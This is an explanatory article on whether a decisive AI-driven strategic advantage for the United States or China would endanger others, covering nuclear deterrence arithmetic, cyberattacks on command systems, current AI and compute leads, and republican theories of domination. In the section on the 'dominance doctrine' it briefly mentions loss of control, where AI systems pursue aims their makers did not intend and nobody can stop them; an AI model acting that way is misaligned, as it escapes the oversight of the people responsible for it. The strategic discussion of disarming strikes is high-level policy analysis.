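# Would a Decisive AI Advantage for the United States or China Be Dangerous?

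## What a decisive AI advantage is, and who fears whose

A decisive AI advantage is a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) large enough to let one country dominate the rest of the world. No country has one today. The United States leads in AI and China comes second, and since about 2024 politicians, company executives and researchers have argued over what either government would do if it gained one. Some fear what China would do, others fear what the United States would do, and a few fear both. They often misunderstand each other because they use the words "lead", "race" and "dominance" for advantages of very different sizes.

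### How large an advantage

A country has an ordinary lead when its AI systems are better than its rivals', or reach its factories and armed forces sooner, but the rivals can still compensate in other ways. Such leads are common in military technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives hypersonic missiles and stealth as examples in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. A country can fall behind in one or two such technologies and still maintain the military balance through its strengths elsewhere.

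A partial advantage is bigger. It improves a state's bargaining position or its chances in a war, but does not let it dictate terms. Mateusz, in a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, imagines a United States that could win a war against the whole BRICS group (a bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China) but only with sizable losses, and one that has the strongest position in every negotiation but still has to compromise. He argues that great strength is often not enough, since the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and failed in all three. Iraq fits his point less well than the others, because the 2003 invasion did remove Saddam Hussein, though American forces could not control what came next.

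A decisive strategic advantage is the top of the scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". How large an advantage is sufficient depends on the rivals. A technology that would have allowed world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough now, according to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*. Domination also takes more than the ability to destroy a rival, since the United States and Russia can already destroy each other but neither can rule the other.

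*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the upper part of this scale by whether the rival's nuclear deterrent still works. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but their nuclear weapons still deter it from going further. The paper's examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, and next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" removes the deterrent as well, perhaps because the leader can track every missile submarine or shoot down whatever missiles survive its first attack. The leader then has a decisive military advantage because the rival has no second-strike capability, meaning it can't retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack.

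A strategic monopoly is more or less Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Subnuclear dominance is the top end of a partial advantage, but only against a country with nuclear weapons, such as the United States or China. Against most other countries, the same lead can be close to decisive. Brazil and Vietnam, for example, have no nuclear weapons and might be unable to resist a hostile power with subnuclear dominance unless a nuclear-armed ally stepped in.

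### Why AI might carry a country that far

Most arguments for a decisive AI advantage depend on superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI of every kind (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), but researchers still use the word in the narrower sense.

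The other ingredient is compute, the advanced chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A large stock of chips would work like a large skilled workforce that a government could buy.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how these ingredients are supposed to produce dominance. The first step is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems. A country that gets there slightly early sees its lead grow at an increasing rate. Next, the leader turns its AI to weapons research and military production. Finally, it shuts down every rival AI programme by using the resulting military power or threatening to use it. The paper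 calls this the "dominance doctrine" and says it depends on the belief that the people who build superintelligence will be able to control it. If they can't, the result is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and nobody can stop them. No country would then have the advantage. Whether the steps would work even if the AI could be controlled is a separate dispute.

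### From Bostrom to the White House

American officials worried about an AI race with China before they took up Bostrom's idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces the worry to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021, a US commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, urged the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. In October 2022, the Biden administration broadly restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Until then, "winning" could mean little more than keeping an ordinary lead. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a stronger view spread in Washington policy circles that human-level AI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a decisive strategic advantage.

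Two essays then brought the idea to a much larger public. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage", and that a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the technology gap between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He thought the advantage would probably hold even against nuclear weapons, which puts his claim at the top of the scale. Dubach's later review, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the essay more convincing on trends in computing and energy than on political coalitions.

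Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the second essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. It proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, restrict its adversaries' supply, and use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The coalition would also share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy, until its adversaries found it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies stayed dominant. He has an interest in this strategy, because Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and stands to gain if they cannot buy chips.

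Mateusz thinks both essays describe Bostrom's idea of a decisive advantage in different words. That fits Aschenbrenner's essay. Amodei's is harder to place, because he would settle for a lead that is "even just a temporary one" and expects rivals to take a deal. That sounds like a partial advantage that he hopes will grow.

Within weeks, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further. In its 2024 annual report, it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the tasks people do. The Trump administration kept the language of a race, opening *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) with the statement that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In the plan's preamble, as quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged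 global technological dominance".

Several of the officials behind the policy meant something more commercial by those phrases than Bostrom's decisive advantage, which the wording alone suggests. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction, according to Transformer. A large share of the world market is an ordinary lead, or at most a partial advantage. Foreign governments cannot reliably tell which meaning Washington intends, and the wording causes other problems too. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

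### Four separate claims

People who want the United States to race for a decisive advantage usually defend the race and take the rest for granted. Mateusz separates what they are assuming into four claims:

1. It is possible to build AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The United States can build it in present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment.
3. It would be good, other things being equal, for the United States to have it.
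4. Racing for it is America's best policy even after rivals react.

A person can accept the earlier claims on this list and reject the later ones. Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, thinks AI will matter enormously but doubts that it will give anyone a decisive lead. Sam Roggeveen quotes him at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* (2026). Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow any American breakthrough closely, and notes that the United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Someone who agrees with him could accept the first claim in theory and still reject the second.

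The third claim is a value judgement, so engineering evidence can't settle it. It also doesn't specify whom the advantage would be good for. Mateusz observes that the claim's defenders, when pressed, tend to answer that it would be good for American, Western or democratic values, or for humanity in general. Those are different answers. A Brazilian or an Indonesian, for example, could accept that an American advantage would serve American values and still see no reason to welcome it.

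The fourth claim does not follow from the third either. China might answer an American project with its own project, with sabotage, or with an attack before the Americans finished. The physicist Max Tegmark bases his objection on this gap between the two claims, arguing in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy goes against US national security interests whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. The fourth claim also compares racing with America's other options. Showing that the United States would finish ahead of China is not enough to support it, because both countries could end up worse off than when they began.

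The list works just as well with "China" in place of "the United States." Plenty of people reject the third claim for China because they think a Chinese advantage would be bad for the world. Many of them wrongly conclude that an American advantage must be good, when both could be bad.

### Two sets of fears

The two sets of fears have much the same structure. In the table, each column heading names the country with the advantage, and each entry gives the outcome that critics fear most.

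| | China holds the advantage | The United States holds the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Military dominance** | Conquest or coercion of other countries, with Taiwan the most exposed | Coercion of any country that resists American aims |
| **Surveillance** | Near-total monitoring of people in China, with the tools exported to other autocracies | Machines that sort everyone's conversations, at home as well as abroad |
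| **Entrenched control** | Communist Party rule that no coup or revolt could end | A president or small group using obedient AI forces to escape elections and courts |

US officials and some AI companies are the main proponents of the view in the left-hand column. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race*. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

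Many of these people have money at stake. Transformer reports that Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and that AI companies and investors have cited China when lobbying against regulation. They may still be right, and their interests differ. For example, Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposes the export controls that Anthropic supports.

The right-hand column has more scattered advocates, including Chinese officials and scholars, people in other countries, and American critics of their own government. The officials mostly object to exclusion. In June 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not belong to the major countries, as the state-run Global Times reported in *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). In December, when reporters asked about CIA help for American AI companies, Mao criticised those who seek "absolute advantage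 and technological monopoly", according to Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026). Her government has its own reasons to object, since it is the target of American chip controls.

Americans have put the military fear more bluntly. A writer in Current Affairs magazine accused Amodei of refining a terrible power to hand it to "the world's most lethal military machine". Tegmark reports that some people privately call the entente strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

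Some people fear a decisive advantage for either country. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second. He argues that so few people are needed to operate AI tools that a democratic government could get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and spies on its own citizens. Even Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win, wrote that superintelligence would give its holders the power to crush dissent, and that anyone would find it difficult to resist using that power.

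## Whether AI could give one state a decisive military advantage

Fears about military dominance are strongest if AI could let a country overcome its rival's nuclear deterrent. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* mentions a fully disarming cyberattack, surveillance that reveals where a rival keeps its nuclear weapons, and AI that outperforms human soldiers. Other writers add missile defence and much faster weapons research and production.

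### Why nuclear retaliation is the hard test

During the Cold War, each superpower expected the other to destroy it in a second strike if it attacked (Goldstein and Salib, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, 2025). Having more tanks or factories did not change this, because a missile can reach a city without first defeating the army that defends it. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, develops the point in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has a far larger arsenal but hasn't been able to make the Kim government stop developing nuclear weapons.

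A country could escape retaliation by destroying or disabling its rival's weapons before launch, shooting them down afterwards, or both. It would have to stop nearly all of them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 China had about 600 nuclear warheads, Russia about 5,460 and the United States about 5,180. Roughly 1,770 of the US warheads were on missiles or at bomber bases. China was still adding to its arsenal, so it probably has more warheads now.

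Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 600 warheads, independently of the others. On average, 6 warheads survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate p for which p⁶⁰⁰ = 0.95, which gives p ≈ 0.9999, or about one failure in 11,700 attempts.

China would find it harder to destroy the American nuclear arsenal than the United States would to destroy China's. If China had a 99% chance of destroying each of the 1,770 deployed American warheads, about 18 would remain on average, and the chance that none remained would be roughly one in 50 million. Other things being equal, advances in AI would therefore endanger China's deterrent before America's.

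Several warheads may share a submarine, a missile or a storage site, so a real arsenal has fewer targets than warheads. If China kept its 600 warheads in 100 places with six in each, an attack with a 99% chance of destroying each place would still leave six warheads on average. But the chance of leaving none would rise to 37%, because warheads would survive or be destroyed in groups of six. The table shows this case and others.

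| Attack on 600 warheads | Chance that none is left to hit the attacker |
|---|---|
| 99% success against each warhead | 0.2% |
| 99% success against each of 100 sites holding six warheads | 37% |
| 99% success against each warhead, then missile defences that stop 90% of the survivors | 55% |
| 99.99% success against each warhead | 94% |
| 99% success against each warhead, plus a 50% chance of disabling the whole command system | 50% |

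Even the best of these figures leaves a 6% chance of losing at least one city. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani discussed such odds on the 80,000 Hours podcast. According to a summary titled *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, they think most leaders would not attempt a first strike without complete certainty, which AI can't supply. They may be right about most leaders, but deterrence also has to work on reckless ones.

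### Attacking the command system

The calculation for separate warheads assumes that each one survives or fails independently. A successful attack on command and control would break that assumption, because no launcher would receive an order to fire and all 600 warheads would be useless at once. If such an attack works with probability q, and the chance of destroying every warhead separately is 0.002, the chance of escaping retaliation is q + (1 − q) × 0.002. The second term is at most 0.002, so the total is almost equal to q. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of escaping therefore needs a command attack that works about 95% of the time, a much lower standard than 99.99% against each warhead. This makes cyberattack the most worrying route.

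The AI would have to get into networks not connected to the internet, stay hidden, and cut every channel that could carry a launch order. Fearon thinks defenders could prevent this by isolating their systems more strictly and combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. Some messages must still go by radio, especially to submarines and mobile launchers. Ordinary encryption has looked a little less safe since December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The printed codes are safer because no mathematical discovery can break a truly random code that the sender uses only once.

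The effects of a cyberattack on communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored the links. Fearon also considers sabotage of the weapons themselves, similar to how the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Sabotaged weapons might take longer to repair than communications. A government can also arrange for its forces to retaliate without a new order. British prime ministers, for example, write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Such arrangements strengthen deterrence but make a mistaken launch more dangerous.

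Attacking the communications that an arsenal depends on is attractive because it could disable many weapons at once. But if the attacker overlooked one backup radio channel, most of the arsenal might remain usable, and nobody could rehearse against the real system to check beforehand.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

To destroy a state's nuclear forces by physical attack, the attacker must know where all of them are. AI would have to combine data from satellites, radar and underwater sensors to track every missile submarine and mobile launcher continuously, and direct weapons to all of them within minutes. It would also have to deal with bombers in the air and warheads in deep storage.

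Fearon doubts that better analysis would be enough for a successful attack. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as intended in an operation that nobody could test, so even a very capable AI would have no good basis for estimating the odds of success. He cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that merging so much sensor data may be computationally intractable, even for a quantum computer. Defenders can make an attack harder with decoys, because the attacker would also have to target every decoy it can't tell from a launcher. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, respectively.

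Geist's argument is less conclusive than the word "intractable" suggests. Results about computational difficulty usually apply to finding exact answers in the hardest cases, so a navy tracking a few submarines might manage with a good approximation. But a good approximation is unlikely to be 99.99% reliable, and the defender can respond to any improvement in tracking that it notices.

### Missile defence

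Fearon thinks perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve than a disarming first strike. The defender would have little time to detect each warhead, distinguish it from decoys and hit it. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel part of the way in orbit can change course unpredictably. A rival that distrusted its missiles could use undersea drones or smuggle small bombs into the country in advance. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon also seems to doubt that AI could detect every smuggling attempt.

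But a defence can be far from perfect if a first strike has already destroyed nearly all the warheads. In the 600-warhead example, stopping 90% of the surviving warheads raises the attacker's chance of escaping all damage from 0.2% to 55%. To raise that chance to 95%, an attacker with this defence would need a first strike with about a 99.9% chance of destroying each warhead, instead of 99.99%. Fearon mostly examines the first strike and the defence separately, so his chapter understates what the two could do together. Smuggled bombs and torpedoes would still get around both.

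### Massed autonomous drones

A drone army would use AI to coordinate huge numbers of cheap aircraft and vehicles, choose targets, and carry on when an enemy jammed the radio links to human operators. Production would limit such an army, since drones need motors, batteries and explosives as well as software. So would the drones' range and enemy countermeasures.

Drones offer at most a partial advantage against a nuclear power. They can threaten part of its nuclear force, as Ukraine showed in June 2025 when it smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields that housed strategic bombers. But they can't reach submarines at sea, and a country that keeps a few nuclear missiles is dangerous to invade however good the invader's drones are. Fearon also guesses that better targeting would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground to take territory. His examples are mixed,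 since drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh but also helped Ukraine hold back Russia.

### Faster weapons research and production

Cheaper production could strengthen every other route to a decisive military advantage. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026) argues that AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then build sensors and missiles quickly enough to make an attack on a rival's nuclear forces realistic. A rival with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time.

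Nuclear deterrence has always depended partly on relative cost, since hiding a launcher is usually cheaper than finding and destroying one. If finding and destroying a launcher costs ten times as much as hiding it, a tenfold fall in the attacker's costs would make the two costs equal. Fearon replies that defenders have many options even without advanced AI. The two sides disagree mainly about whether those options will stay cheap enough, and neither has good data on this.

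*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that a country would need two to five years to break out after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. During that time a defender could expand its arsenal, keep its forces on higher alert or find allies, although the attacker could adapt faster. The essay adds that more accurate missiles might allow much smaller warheads, reducing civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. The lower death toll might make a leader more willing to order an attack, even though it would not make the attack more likely to work.

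A programme of that size would be hard to hide for two to five years. The rival would notice the new factories and satellites, and might attack before the programme finished.

### Methods nobody has foreseen

Fearon argues that countermeasures are likely to work because the attacker has to defeat all of them on the first attempt, while the defender needs only a few warheads to get through. He also expects that no AI, however intelligent, could break the laws of physics, predict which plan a general will choose by flipping a coin in private, or calculate how a war will turn out when most of the relevant information is unavailable. He concludes that AI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence that a disarming strike against well-prepared nuclear forces would succeed.

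People who expect superintelligence reply that it may find methods nobody foresees, and that defenders can't build countermeasures against a weapon they have never imagined. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes new "wonder weapons" among the things a country with a large enough lead could develop. The Modern War Institute at West Point considers a first-mover advantage from such a weapon certainly possible.

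Fearon calls this kind of argument "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. He argues that if people may assume any ability that physics permits, they can imagine endless threats and no defence against them. On that assumption, he adds, racing wouldn't make sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own leaders with such powers. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, similarly sees "a great deal of hype" about military AI, and gives as a leading example the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* that superintelligence could prompt a disarming strike.

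The Calvinball objection is a fair complaint about how people argue, but it doesn't rule out an unforeseen AI weapon that could defeat a nuclear arsenal. A careful survey of practical weapons in 1935 would have missed the atomic bomb, since scientists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. The bomb then took more than six years and an enormous industrial project, and its makers tested the more complicated design before using it. An unforeseen AI weapon would probably have to be built and tested too. Its owner would also have to trust it to work against an entire nuclear arsenal the first time. Defenders can prepare for surprises without knowing what they will be, by spreading out their forces and keeping several means of delivery. The possibility of a surprise is a good reason to be less certain than Fearon, but not a reason to think a decisive advantage is likely.

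### How long armies take to absorb a new technology

Better AI does not automatically make a country more powerful. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose geopolitical power as AGI develops. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) treats the intelligence of a country's models as the most important factor, but says China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster in its economy and security services and by selling cheap AI abroad.

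*Engines of Power* (2023), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding with Allan Dafoe, examines the military effects of general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and computers, which change many parts of an economy. Its main case is electricity. Generators and electric lighting were on sale by the 1880s, but armed forces gained much of the benefit decades later, through radio, better control of naval guns and electrically powered factories. Ding and Dafoe conclude that such technologies affect armies broadly but after a delay, and favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology. Ding argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that spreading a technology through the whole economy matters more than inventing it first.

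On this evidence, a rival would have years to copy an AI breakthrough before the country that invented it had integrated it into its military. The usual reply is that AI, unlike electricity, can do research. Recursive self-improvement could rapidly widen a small lead, as IAPS argues, and AI could design factories and training methods as well as weapons.

That reply works best where research causes the delay, but in Ding's account much of the delay comes later, when organisations retrain people and rebuild equipment. Fearon similarly objects that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open dangerous windows of vulnerability, but they expect testing and bureaucracy to lag far behind the technology. If AI systems and robots eventually replaced most of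 the people involved, the history of electricity would be a poor guide to these delays.

Anthropic claims that a government could field a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". It gives targeting, drone coordination and the discovery of software flaws as examples, and reports that China's armed forces already use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate unmanned vehicles. Anthropic is an interested party, but the claim is believable for software. An army with thousands of drones could quickly install a better model on them, but it couldn't acquire ten times as many drones as quickly. Cyberattack, the route that could disable a whole arsenal at once, needs the least new hardware, so the delays that slowed the adoption of past military technologies offer the least protection against it.

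### How large the American lead is now

The United States leads China in publicly available models by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index of general ability, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it grows each day until a better open-weight model appears. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

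The lag in cybersecurity is longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier evaluations.

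These comparisons are between open and closed models, which only roughly correspond to Chinese and American ones. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories seem to be moving towards keeping the weights of their best models private, so the best open-weight model may not be the best Chinese one. Dan Wang compares the laboratories directly in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) and puts the American lead at six to nine months. A Stanford report in April found that China had "nearly erased" the lead, according to Rogelberg's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026). The two estimates may differ partly because they use different measures, since a small gap in test scores can still take months to close.

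America's lead in compute is much larger. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Anthropic would benefit from that policy, but independent estimates also show a wide gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) also puts Huawei's output at about 4% of Nvidia's. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This gap is smaller than the one in chip output partly because Chinese companies also use foreign chips.

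National compute totals exaggerate the advantage of any one American project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that AI progress depends on how much compute a country concentrates in a single effort. If China pooled its chips and American companies kept theirs separate, China could catch up or take the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times China's compute, but that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He expects the American laboratory's research to be only about 1.9 times as fast, because running more experiments at once doesn't speed up research in proportion.

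Unreleased models make the real gap uncertain. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score privately before releasing a model that achieved it. American companies sometimes hold models back, and Parrack mentions a release that OpenAI cancelled over safety concerns. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. Parrack also thinks that a state able to steal model weights or research secrets could erase much of the American lead overnight.

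A lead of three to nine months is far shorter than the two to five years that *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* allows for a breakout. Even the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes to secure by 2028 would reach two years only at its upper end. For the United States to gain a decisive advantage, its lead would therefore have to grow a great deal, through recursive self-improvement or a cut in China's access to chips. China would first have to overtake the United States, then build a large lead of its own, and then deal with the larger American arsenal.

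### What a partial advantage could still do

A partial advantage is much easier to get, and it could still change who wins a war. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Better AI doesn't make a rival back down when the rival's survival is at stake. It helps more in disputes over territory that the rival values but won't risk its cities for.

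Taiwan is the most dangerous example, because both governments might take large risks over it. American bases in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and Fearon suggests that AI-improved targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island. American and allied forces could protect themselves in the same ways that nuclear forces do, such as by moving their launchers around, but this would take time.

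Cyberattacks could also matter a great deal in a conventional war. If one country could remove every intruder from its own military networks while disabling its rival's communications and surveillance, its forces would become much more effective, at least for a while. Fearon isn't sure whether this is realistic. If both countries could break into each other's systems, he expects each to trust its own plans less, which might make them slightly more reluctant to start a war.

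Compute would add to these advantages even if the two countries' models were equally good. Parrack calculates that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, enough to put several defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. If China spent half of its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left (8.5 of its nine units, compared with half of China's one). AI workers could strengthen an economy or an army, and the government that controlled them would negotiate knowing that its rival was falling further behind.

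Countries without nuclear weapons have the most to fear from a partial advantage, because Fearon's main reasons for expecting deterrence to hold depend on the defender being able to destroy some of the attacker's cities. Japan, for example, has no such weapons of its own and relies on an American promise to risk nuclear war on its behalf.

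## Why overwhelming power threatens others even when its holder means no harm

Few people in Japan expect the United States to attack them, so they might think an American advantage would pose no danger to them. There is an argument that it would, and that a Chinese advantage would be dangerous for the same reasons, even if both governments meant well today. It has three premises:

1. A decisive strategic advantage removes the outside checks on its holder.
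2. Other countries cannot verify the holder's intentions, which may also change with a new leader.
3. The holder cannot credibly promise to restrain itself in the future.

The conclusion is that a decisive advantage endangers everyone else, whatever its holder intends now.

The claim about outside checks is nearly true by definition, because a government that can dominate the world has little to fear from foreign armies, sanctions or alliances. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a strategic monopoly would leave "the fate of rivals subject to its will". Courts and elections at home might still restrain the government, but foreigners do not control them. The argument is weaker for a partial advantage, which leaves more of the outside checks in place.

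The longer the advantage lasts, the less others can rely on its holder's good intentions. If each new leader independently has a 95% chance of being someone who would never abuse the advantage, the chance that ten successive leaders are all such people is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A ruler who stays in power for decades postpones the risk of a bad successor, but that ruler's intentions can change.

Saying that one country's power "endangers" another can mean that the other country is more likely to suffer harm, or that it is at the powerful country's mercy, whether or not any harm follows. The philosopher Philip Pettit has long argued that being at another's mercy is bad in itself.

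### The kindly master

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. In Persuasion's interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, he describes an example the Romans used to explain freedom, a slave whose master is so gentle and gullible that the slave can do almost anything. The Romans still considered the slave unfree, because the slave could act only as long as the master allowed it. Jeremy Bentham and later liberals thought people were free if nobody interfered with them, which would make the slave free for as long as the master stays kind.

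Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) defines interfering with a choice as removing one of the options, replacing it (for example by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. It defines dominating people as having unchecked power to interfere in their important choices, whether or not one uses it. An employer who can fire workers for their political opinions has this power over their speech even if he always lets them speak. Pettit thinks protection is sufficient, even if incomplete, when people can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He also thinks social norms can sometimes provide this security without a law.

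Under his definition, people can be dominated without knowing about the other party's power, but the party holding that power must know it has it. A government that secretly built AI able to disable every rival's weapons would therefore dominate those rivals before they found out. It would not dominate them yet if it didn't realise what the AI could do.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, or ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. On Pettit's reading of him, the stronger party can end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse its power, so a master could put things right just by being kind. Pettit's view seems better suited to a lasting AI advantage, because a government that renounced its power could later take it back.

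### From persons to states

Pettit's political example is Britain's treatment of its American colonies. In 1766 Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a hated tax, but declared at the same time that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished, so the colonists were still at its mercy.

The analogy with the slave is imperfect because states do not have feelings or lives of their own. Pettit accepts that dominating a group matters only because of what it does to the people in it. If a foreign government could overrule Brazil's elected government at will, Brazilian voters would have less control over their own lives. The analogy still works fairly well when a government represents its people.

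It is less clear whether China has the same claim. Gädeke (2016) explains in *The Domination of States* that Pettit gives a claim against foreign domination only to states that represent their people, which can include some undemocratic states if they are not oppressive. Pettit thinks it "would be madness" to extend this claim to oppressive states, since it could protect them while they murdered their citizens. But he also says that every people has a claim, however its state is organised. If China's government is oppressive, an American advantage might wrong the Chinese people without wronging their government.

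Gädeke thinks that distinction fails. She argues that even people who have no say in their government keep a collective power to found a different one, and that whoever dominates their state also dominates them in their use of that power. She also rejects the defence that foreign domination could make individuals freer overall. She sees domination as a continuing relationship, not a single act. Her argument is persuasive against a permanent American advantage. If the United States overthrew the Communist Party and kept the power to overthrow its successor, it would dominate the Chinese people in the Party's place.

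A common objection to Pettit is that if unused power is enough for domination, domination is everywhere. The United States could already defeat Mexico in a war, but it would face a long occupation of about 130 million people, damage to its own trade and the hostility of other powers. These checks on American power are incomplete, and Mexico may well be dominated to some degree. A decisive advantage would weaken the checks that protect every other country, all at once, and leave no rival great power to ask for help.

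### Whether capability alone is a threat

Scholars of international relations disagree about how much a state's intentions matter. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago argues that great powers have reason to fear each other's capabilities whatever their governments say. He assumes that no authority stands above states. He also assumes, as E-International Relations summarises it, that all great powers have some offensive military capability, that none can be certain the others won't use it, that survival is their most important goal, and that they act rationally. He concludes that the safest policy for a great power is to gain as much power as it can.

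Mearsheimer thinks even very strong states rarely dominate much beyond their own region. According to a review in VQR, he considers the United States the only regional hegemon of modern times, and thinks no state has dominated the world or is likely to. But his book makes an exception for a state that could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation, and such a state would have a decisive military advantage.

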